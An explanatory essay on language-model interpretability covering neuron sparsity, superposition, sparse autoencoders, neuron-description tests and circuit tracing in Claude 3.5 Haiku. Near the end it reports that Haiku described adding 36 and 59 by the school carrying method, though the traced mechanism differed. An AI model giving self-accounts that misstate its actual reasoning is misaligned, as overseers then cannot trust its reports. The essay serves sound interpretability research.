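Most neurons contribute little to any particular token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models could do without. For each token, the researchers kept the neurons with the strongest activations, set the rest to zero, and measured how much the model's loss, or prediction error, rose. They allowed a rise of 2.9 percent, a figure from a paper by the interpretability company Goodfire, which had run a similar test on one model.

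Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token. In each of the four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

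| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The families cover different ranges of size, so the last column doesn't show that Granite scales better than Gemma. In all of them, the number rises with model size while the share falls, so there is more to follow in a larger model even though it uses a smaller part of itself. Just reading out the 286,000 activations for one token, at one per second, would take more than three days.

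The results are harder to interpret for the other six models, which are mixtures of experts. In such a model, a layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Expert neurons look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But the router has already sorted the tokens, and a neuron that receives only a narrow range of tokens will look selective whatever it computes. In two of these models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore comes from the sorting. This may not hold for the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and the researchers have not yet run the check there.

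The share also depends on which neurons one counts. Goodfire reported that its model could keep about 7.8 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts, but that test removed none from another expert that is always on. Inneratom-ai found that the model was keeping about 18 percent of its active neurons when that expert was included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent.

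Even for dense models, the figure of 286,000 depends on one particular rule, which keeps the strongest activations. A strongly active neuron with small outgoing weights may hardly affect the prediction, so a better rule might need fewer. The total can also depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model responsible for one grammatical skill. They needed about 100 times fewer parts when they counted the activations of individual neurons than when they counted the numbers that each layer of neurons passes on.

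### Why does a gas have a temperature?

The argument so far rests mostly on large numbers, which prove very little on their own. Nobody can follow the more than 10^22 molecules in a litre of air, yet their temperature is a short and useful summary of what they are doing. There might be an equally simple description of 286,000 neurons.

A network can have an enormous number of paths and still be simple enough to explain in one sentence. If every weight in the recognizer with ten hidden layers were set to the same positive number, it would still have 6.4 × 10^32 paths, all of them active for any image with ink in every square. But the network would only add up the ink and multiply the total by a constant, which is useless for recognizing digits. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes earlier work showing that the complexity of the functions a network can represent grows exponentially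 with depth, but training does not necessarily use all of that capacity.

Trained networks also have fewer independent routes than the counts suggest. When Veit and colleagues deleted one block from their 54-block network, they removed half of its routes. This made no noticeable difference unless the block was one of the few that shrink the image. Deleting ten blocks left about one route in a thousand, and the network still classified around 80 percent of the images correctly. A 15-layer network without skip connections did no better than guessing when they deleted any one layer.

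Most of the routes also contributed little to training. More than 95 percent of them ran through 19 to 35 blocks, but routes longer than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing to the adjustments made during training. That still leaves hundreds of trillions of shorter routes. In a small transformer with two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues similarly found that routes through two heads, one after another, had only a small effect on the predictions, so they could focus on the direct route and the individual heads. They expected combinations of heads to matter more in larger models.

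Redundancy makes a network less complicated than its path count suggests, but a summary like temperature requires more than redundancy. Temperature can summarize a gas because molecules of the same kind are interchangeable, so the gas stays just as hot if two of them trade places. Neurons are not interchangeable in this way. If neurons A and B in the loan network swap their outgoing weights, the score becomes 2B − A. The applicant with an income of 3 still gets a loan, but the one with an income of 5 now scores −3 and doesn't.

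Temperature is also useful for only some questions. It helps predict whether a tyre will burst, but not where one molecule will be in a minute. A network has useful averages too, such as the share of digits it gets right, but they may not help explain a single case, such as why it read a particular 9 as a 4.

Physicists' methods can still be useful. *Dissecting the Interplay* applies them to a simplified transformer and summarizes how the model has learned to combine its attention paths. The summary assigns a number to every pair of paths, including each path paired with itself. Two layers of two heads have four paths and so ten different pairs, which is manageable. For 10^48 paths, the summary would be far longer than the model unless the numbers followed a simple pattern.

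For size to defeat understanding, then, it must also be true that the contributions do not group into a few regular parts. A part can contain any number of neurons or paths, provided that it does one describable job and keeps doing it on new inputs. People could then treat it as a chunk. If the groups were different for every input, someone would have to work them out afresh for each decision, and if there were thousands of them, even good names would not make the whole easy to grasp. Counting neurons can't settle which of these is the case. (There are proofs that some functions have no short explanation, but they don't rest on size alone.)

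A large network may have too many parts to follow, even if each part is easy to describe. Elhage and colleagues thought they understood transformers with a single attention layer about as well as someone understands a large database. They could say what every entry meant and how the model used it, and the method no longer seemed mysterious to them, but there was still "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head". Burrell's spam filter poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

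For narrow tasks, though, a large model can rely on a small group of neurons. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, which has hundreds of thousands of neurons, makes a verb agree with its subject. The model had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". In some phrases, another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers selected the neurons that seemed to matter most and fixed all the others at their average activations. With about 200 neurons left unfixed, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb. When the researchers fixed those neurons instead and left the rest alone, the preference almost disappeared.

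The gap between 200 and 286,000 arises partly because the studies asked different questions. Arora and colleagues asked about one choice between two forms of a verb, while the 23-model study tried to preserve everything the models predict about ordinary text. A decision about a loan or a diagnosis presumably falls somewhere in between. Even 200 neurons are about fifty times as many items as a person can hold in mind, so people would have to group them into larger units to reason about them. If most of them registered whether the subject was singular or plural, "the neurons that track grammatical number" might describe them well enough.

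## Do the parts of a network correspond to concepts people have?

A label such as "the neurons that track grammatical number" helps only if it is accurate. Early work on image networks suggested that such labels can be. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, describes neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Curve detectors combine into a circle detector, and detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues combine into a detector for dogs' heads. Some neurons that had seemed inscrutable turned out to be understandable.

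One neuron, numbered 4e:55, didn't correspond to a single concept because it responded strongly to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that people see as unrelated. Knowing that 4e:55 is active isn't enough to tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and every later neuron that uses 4e:55 receives the same ambiguous number. The problem seemed worse in language models. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, which are the messages browsers send to websites.

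A neuron that responds to both cats and cars may be detecting a property they share, such as sleekness. *What are polysemantic neurons* describes how to check this by generating many images that strongly activate the neuron and looking in them for other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to this explainer, researchers who tried this on such neurons found only cats and cars. That counts against sleekness, but it doesn't rule out a shared property that nobody has thought of.

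### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network can store more features than it has neurons because several features can share a neuron. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it.

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations can be negative. We can plot any pair of activations as a point on a sheet of paper, and each feature can have its own direction from the centre. Two features can be at right angles, one along each neuron's axis. Five features can fit if their directions are 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon.

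| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| car | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| tree | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| cup | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 responds strongly to cats and weakly to cars and cups, and its activation turns negative for trees and boats. Someone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic, but a later layer can tell the features apart by using both neurons. To check for a car, it multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in the car row and adds the results. If the picture shows only a car, this gives 0.31² + 0.95², or 1. The checks for a cat and a tree each give 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, although the picture shows neither. The checks for a boat and a cup each give −0.81, because their directions are further from the car's. If the later layer subtracts 0.31 from every result and applies the usual cut-off at zero, only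 the car remains.

This fails when features occur together. A picture of a cat in a tree sets the activations to 0.19 and 0.59, the sums of the two rows. The checks for cat and tree now give 0.19 each, and the check for a car gives 0.62. After the subtraction and the cut-off, the later layer detects only a car. Superposition therefore works well only if most features are absent most of the time, which is true of most things a photograph might show or a sentence might mention.

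Superposition also works much better with more neurons. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 0.03. A standard probability argument shows that such a layer has room for more than 20 billion directions, no two of which overlap by more than 0.31. Doubling the number of neurons squares this guaranteed minimum. In 2022, Anthropic researchers led by Nelson Elhage trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that superposition could arise on its own, sometimes as this same pentagon.

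If large networks work this way, attempts to label neurons are unlikely to succeed. Cats and cars would share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other, and another training run might have paired cats with a different concept. Knowing which concepts share a neuron would then reveal almost nothing about how the network makes its decisions.

But a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In the simplest, the network represents features as directions that don't line up with its neurons, which can happen with only two features and two neurons. Suppose a cat sets the activations to 0.71 and 0.71, and a car sets them to 0.71 and −0.71. Neuron 1 responds equally to cats and cars, but the two directions are at right angles, so two neurons are enough to represent both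 features without interference.

### Replacing neurons with a dictionary

If features are directions that run across many neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. It takes the list of activations x from one layer and calculates a much longer list of feature strengths, f = max(0, Ex + b). It then tries to rebuild the original activations as Df. Here E, b and D are tables of numbers learned in training, which minimizes

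|x − Df|² + λ × (the sum of the feature strengths).

The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy, and the second penalizes using many features at once. λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is a direction, like a row of the pentagon table. Given enough pictures of single objects, an autoencoder with five dictionary entries could in principle recover all five directions from the activations of two neurons.

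Sparse autoencoders were appealing in 2023 because individual neurons scored so badly on interpretability. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the median neuron in Anthropic's small model got 0 out of 14 points on an interpretability rubric, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic's researchers used an autoencoder to turn a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* found that such features were easier to interpret than the directions other methods produced, at least by automated ratings.

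But a dictionary describes a reconstruction of the model, which can be poor. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model, so that later layers received the rebuilt activations. The model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The dictionary had evidently left out much of what the model needed for its predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that autoencoders can also find plausible-looking features in networks with random weights. By December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering toward more directly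 useful problems.

Meanwhile, some evidence suggested that individual neurons could be reasonable units to interpret. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched seven language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. Early layers seemed to use superposition, with small groups of neurons representing many features. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context. Arora and colleagues later reported that accounting for a model's behaviour takes no more active neurons than autoencoder features. This removed one reason to prefer autoencoder features, but it did not show that people could say what the neurons meant.

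### The case that neurons were orderly all along

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued that the field had misinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron he had helped make famous. He wrote that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that networks are "already clean", meaning that researchers can study neurons directly without untangling them first.

In his new interpretation, 4e:55 responds to a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, lists other things that activate it, including the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, and the V-shaped sprays of water from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels reduce its activation.

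The error apparently came from the tools researchers use to see what a neuron responds to. They often let a program adjust an image until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur, which made the neuron look like an animal detector. Cammarata constrained the generated images to activate the network as real photographs do. He also looked at both what raises and what lowers the neuron's activation, and its response to roundness is hard to explain if it detects animals.

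If flames reliably activate neuron 4e:55, the earlier report that such neurons respond only to cats and cars is incomplete. InceptionV1 is public, so anyone can check this.

*Zoom In* also seemed to contain direct evidence of superposition. A car detector appeared to pass its signal to a set of dog neurons, suggesting that the network stored the car signal there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now writes that no later layer uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same form. According to Leiphone, he found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, as both cars and dogs do in many photographs.

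### How "iy" became "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect one thing during training, then also something related to it, then something related to that. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the letters and the phrase were unrelated.

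Leiphone gives a longer chain, in which a neuron that responds to yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, then to round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli. People can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps, so a chain that someone constructs after seeing the finished neuron is weak evidence that training followed it.

Watching a network train gives better evidence. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original design, which still produced messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They came to respond to neighboring features, as his account predicts. He also tried to force superposition by cutting a layer from 480 neurons to ten and training the network again. According to Leiphone, all ten were interpretable and each covered more, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors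 for curves at different angles. This counts against the idea that a network short of neurons must combine unrelated features. Curves are common in photographs, though, and superposition works worst for features that often occur together, so a layer that mostly represents rare features might be a harder test.

The largest improvement came from changing the network. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version. The result held across a 300-fold range of network sizes. In small versions, a single neuron might respond to all cars, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. As in the digit experiments described earlier, changing the design made the network easier to interpret.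 But the original network was evidently harder to interpret than the essay's title suggests.

### What does it mean for a neuron to have one job?

For language models, Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active, and each may have its own function. In many current models, each neuron computes two weighted sums, g and u, and its activation is roughly max(0, g) × u. The first sum acts as a gate, and because the second can be positive or negative, the neuron can be strongly active in either direction.

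In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. They report similar results for much larger models.

Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figures also depend on what one regards as a single thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job or two. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and says he restored the number because early readers felt lost without it. When he examined smaller sets more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

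The threshold can change how many concepts a neuron seems to represent. Suppose the *Titanic* neuron's activation is 9 for the ship, 3 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines (these numbers are invented). Someone who ignores activations below 5 will find one concept, while someone who counts everything above zero will find three, or one broad concept to do with old ships. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) found something like this in several language models. Even neurons that mattered a great deal for one concept consistently responded to others as well, but their activations for different concepts fell in separate ranges with little overlap. This could be evidence that neurons are messy, or that their strongest activations are orderly.

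The difference between 1.7 percent in 2023 and 90 percent in 2026 is less dramatic than it looks because the models, tools and standards all changed. A neuron with related offshoots passes the new standard. The pseudonymous researchers at inneratom-ai say they will test the 90 percent estimate with a labelling study.

### Testing the descriptions

A label can sound right and still be useless for prediction, so *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more informative evidence. This technical companion to Cammarata's essay, released in November, studies the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

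Tigges and colleagues first tested whether weak activations matter. They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the experts that the model chose for each token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai later extended this test to other models. If weak activations contribute little, a description of a neuron can focus on the strong ones, which are easier to describe. But Bushnaq had warned, in connection with autoencoders, that a small-looking rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability, so a 2.9 percent rise may not be negligible.

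Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output, to learn what each neuron does within the model. They grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This method can show that two dissimilar texts activate a neuron for the same purpose, which might not be clear from a collection of example texts. The researchers also found some neurons that were "genuinely polysemantic".

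AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. One neuron fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the phrase refers to the very rich. The researchers tested such descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
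- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and substituting the simulated activations recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be restored. This applied to strong activations.
- **Writing.** From the description, a model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

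Detection is the easiest of these to overrate. Random text rarely mentions wealth inequality, so even the vague description "fires on political complaints about money" would probably do well for the percent-sign neuron. A small error rate also matters more for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge wrongly predicts firing in 5 percent of the rest, the judge will produce about 50 false alarms for each real firing. A harder test would use passages about inequality that contain "1%" in some other sense.

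The simulation result is stronger because it tests whether the description can replace the neuron while the model is running. Descriptions that only sounded plausible could not have recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage. But about a quarter of that damage remains even when only one neuron is replaced at a time, and the shortfall could grow if someone replaced thousands at once.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different worry, which is that the results depend on the texts. People want to understand a model's workings partly because models behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that succeed on ordinary documents may fail where they are needed most. The post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and patterns that the model has to learn from the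 prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell people more than they could learn by reading the prompt. A description of the percent-sign neuron may struggle to meet that standard when the prompt plainly complains about the 1%.

### John the Ripper and John the Evangelist

Most descriptions of neurons focus on what makes them fire, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes through a transformer. If this list combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it fired.

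A neuron rarely seems to add two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs are as oddly mixed as those of 4e:55, but it adds "John" in both cases. The program is John the Ripper, and tradition names the evangelist as John.

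An earlier automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron plays this role through negative activations, so someone who studied only its positive activations would have missed it. Both are good reasons to distrust older scores that rated neurons only by their inputs.

The 1 percent covers only a particular kind of mixture in a sample of cases, so it is not the share of neurons that people fail to understand. A neuron can add just one concept and still be hard to understand if nobody recognizes that concept. Even a clear output doesn't fully explain a neuron's role, because someone still has to find out why this neuron fired for those two questions and not for one about Paul.

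Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Earlier researchers had taken this as a sign that neurons were the wrong unit of study. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could interpret them even though no single neuron contained the answer. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to follow a concept through the model.

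*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons were useful. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in altered models. The neurons' labels evidently capture something real, although training on examples still finds patterns that the chosen neurons miss.

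### Could both sides be right about superposition?

Superposition might exist in one part of a transformer and not in another. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the MLPs, which are a transformer's layers of ordinary neurons. One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs much more compression. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 459,000 neurons, but its residual stream holds only 4,096 numbers for each token. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another in that space, so the lists of numbers that the neurons add to it must overlap.

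Another reason is interference. With 1,000 neurons and features in random directions, each feature present shifts the reading for any other by about 0.03. If 100 features are present, these shifts typically add up to about 0.3, since some cancel out. With 1,000 features, they add up to about 1, which is as large as the signal. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into working pieces. It found fewer pieces in the neuron layers than there were neurons. A network that packed extra features into its neurons might be expected to have more pieces than neurons.

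She believes this largely because of theory and small artificial models, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found evidence of superposition in early layers, which counts against her view. But if she is right, that would explain how people could find readable neurons even though the residual stream is tangled. Researchers might then label neurons directly but still need autoencoders or similar tools to interpret the residual stream.

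### Orderly by an unfamiliar rule

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes enthusiasts who thought Cammarata's essay was historic and researchers who disagreed. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

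Potts's criticism was fairer in October than now, because the November studies tested predictions. It still applies to the broadest claims, which are based on preliminary audits.

If the optimists are right about neurons, interpreting neuron 4e:55 as a V-shape detector is a success, since people know what a V shape is and can use the description to predict what the neuron will do. But nobody sorting photographs by hand would put foxes, flames and sports cars together. Similarly, the John neuron groups things by a shared name, while people would group them by what they are. People can understand both rules once someone has found them, but they would not have chosen them.

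Some neurons may follow rules for which people have no concept at all. A comment on the superposition essay imagines someone studying a detector whose reading rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. To a person who has never heard of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, it looks like a detector with two unrelated jobs. A physicist would see only one. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can therefore depend on what the observer knows, and a low score for a network may partly measure the limits of the person or program doing the rating. (Whether people can learn such concepts from a network is another matter.)

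This changes the mismatch Burrell described but doesn't remove it. In her 25 patchwork pictures, the parts of a network seemed to follow no pattern a person could recognize. If most neurons in large models do have functions people can describe, much of the difficulty is that the network has a great many categories and they differ from ours.

### Why labels are not enough

Cammarata's 90 percent and Hilton's 0.01 percent could both be roughly right, because Cammarata estimated how many neuron poles have a main function, while Hilton estimated how much of the model people understand, including how the neurons work together. There is no agreed unit for that understanding, so Hilton's figure is best taken as a judgment of scale.

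The loan network shows that someone can know exactly what each neuron represents and still be unable to explain a decision. Neuron A represents the income left over after debt, and B represents the amount by which twice the debt exceeds income. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 activates both neurons, and so does an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4. A labeled list of active neurons would be the same for both people, but the lender approves one and refuses the other. Explaining the difference requires knowing how strongly each neuron fired and that the score is 2A − B. That explanation fits on one line for two neurons, but it could involve thousands of connections for the 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found behind a choice of verb.

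Each weight in Burrell's spam filter belongs to one known word, so it is easier to interpret than any neuron in Cammarata's essay. Even so, the weights together didn't match a human reader's reason for distrusting the email. Large language models may do better because their neurons can represent more than single words. A neuron for requests from strangers to share a fortune would come close to that reason. Someone would still have to show that this neuron, and not the word "please", had changed the verdict.

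## How much of a single decision can be traced and put into words today?

To show that one word or one neuron changed a decision, researchers need to know how the active parts of a network affected each other on that input. The best-known method for this is circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model.

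### From a prompt to a graph

In one example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Haiku might do the same, or it might have memorized that sentences like this one end in "Austin".

The researchers first replace the neurons with features that are easier to read. To find these features, they train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It uses the input to a layer of neurons to predict what the layer will add to the residual stream, rather than reconstructing the layer's activations. Each feature takes input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. People label a feature by reading texts that activate it.

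The imitation is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neuron layers in a smaller model, its top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and freeze the attention shares at the values the original model computed. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output, but only for that prompt.

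Once these values are fixed, a feature with activation a, connected to a later feature by weight w, contributes a × w to it. The later feature adds up these contributions and applies its cut-off, like a neuron in the loan network. Unlike a weight in the loan network, w sums every direct route between the two features, including those through attention. A program calculates these contributions by working backwards from "Austin".

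The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so another program estimates how much each part influences the output and removes the weakest parts. Ameisen and colleagues show what this pruning loses for a prompt that ends in a made-up acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important parts comes from parts that remain after pruning.

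| Parts kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 parts is about as large as anyone would want to read, and by this measure it leaves more than 40 percent unexplained.

Next, a researcher groups similar features by hand. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to different forms of the word "digital", but they matter there only because the word starts with D, so the researcher puts them in one group. The Dallas graph reduces to groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Dallas features activate the Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so Haiku seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

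All of this describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorized a sentence about Dallas.

These tests are easier to pass than they may seem, because the researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and choose the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. A graph makes much finer predictions about how strongly each feature affects each other one. Across pairs of features, the predicted and measured strengths had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. The predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse for distant ones.

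### What the error terms leave out

The corrections that make the replacement match the original appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node sends input to features but receives none, and nobody can label it, so the trace stops there. In one example, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Transcoders learn from ordinary text and are likely to do worst on strange text like this.

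Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another, only which information it moved. In one multiple-choice question, Haiku was asked when World War II ended and correctly answered "B", the option for 1945. The graph traced this answer to features that respond to the option's letter, but did not show how the model had picked out 1945, which is the main thing to explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention by the features that produce it.

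The graphs also show only active features, although a decision can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku made up an answer about someone obscure, a researcher has to think of looking for the "can't answer" features, which the graph omits, and then find out why they were inactive. Similarly, a diagram of the loan network's active neurons would leave out B whenever B being inactive helped an applicant.

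### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95 without writing out any steps. Its graph shows separate routes running at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to a feature for sums that end in 5. A third works at a precision between the two. Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so together the routes give 95. No carrying is needed because the estimate determines the tens digit.

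The model needs the step that pairs 6 with 9 because, as Ameisen and colleagues show, a feature can't recognize a sum directly. Suppose a feature gets one number from each of the two digits being added, and fires if the total of those numbers is above zero. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both totals are positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four numbers, so together they add up to the same positive amount, and at least one of them must be positive. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. The model instead uses features for particular pairs, much as children memorize that 6 and 9 make 15.

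When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit but ending in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about this kind of number-matching. The broader result is more solid. Interfering with the last-digit route left the size estimate mostly intact, and interfering with the size estimate didn't change the last digit.

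The pair feature was also active in texts that contain no sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught at school, which differs from the one they found the model using. The graph for "95" in that conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add by whatever means gave the right answers.

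The school method predicts Haiku's answer to every sum Haiku gets right, so it would do well on the prediction test described earlier. But it gives no reason to expect that Haiku has a feature for "near 92" or that disturbing that feature would change the answer. People's accounts of their own reasoning can also match their answers without describing how they reached them.

### A quarter of the prompts

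Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so another team might have arrived at a different figure.

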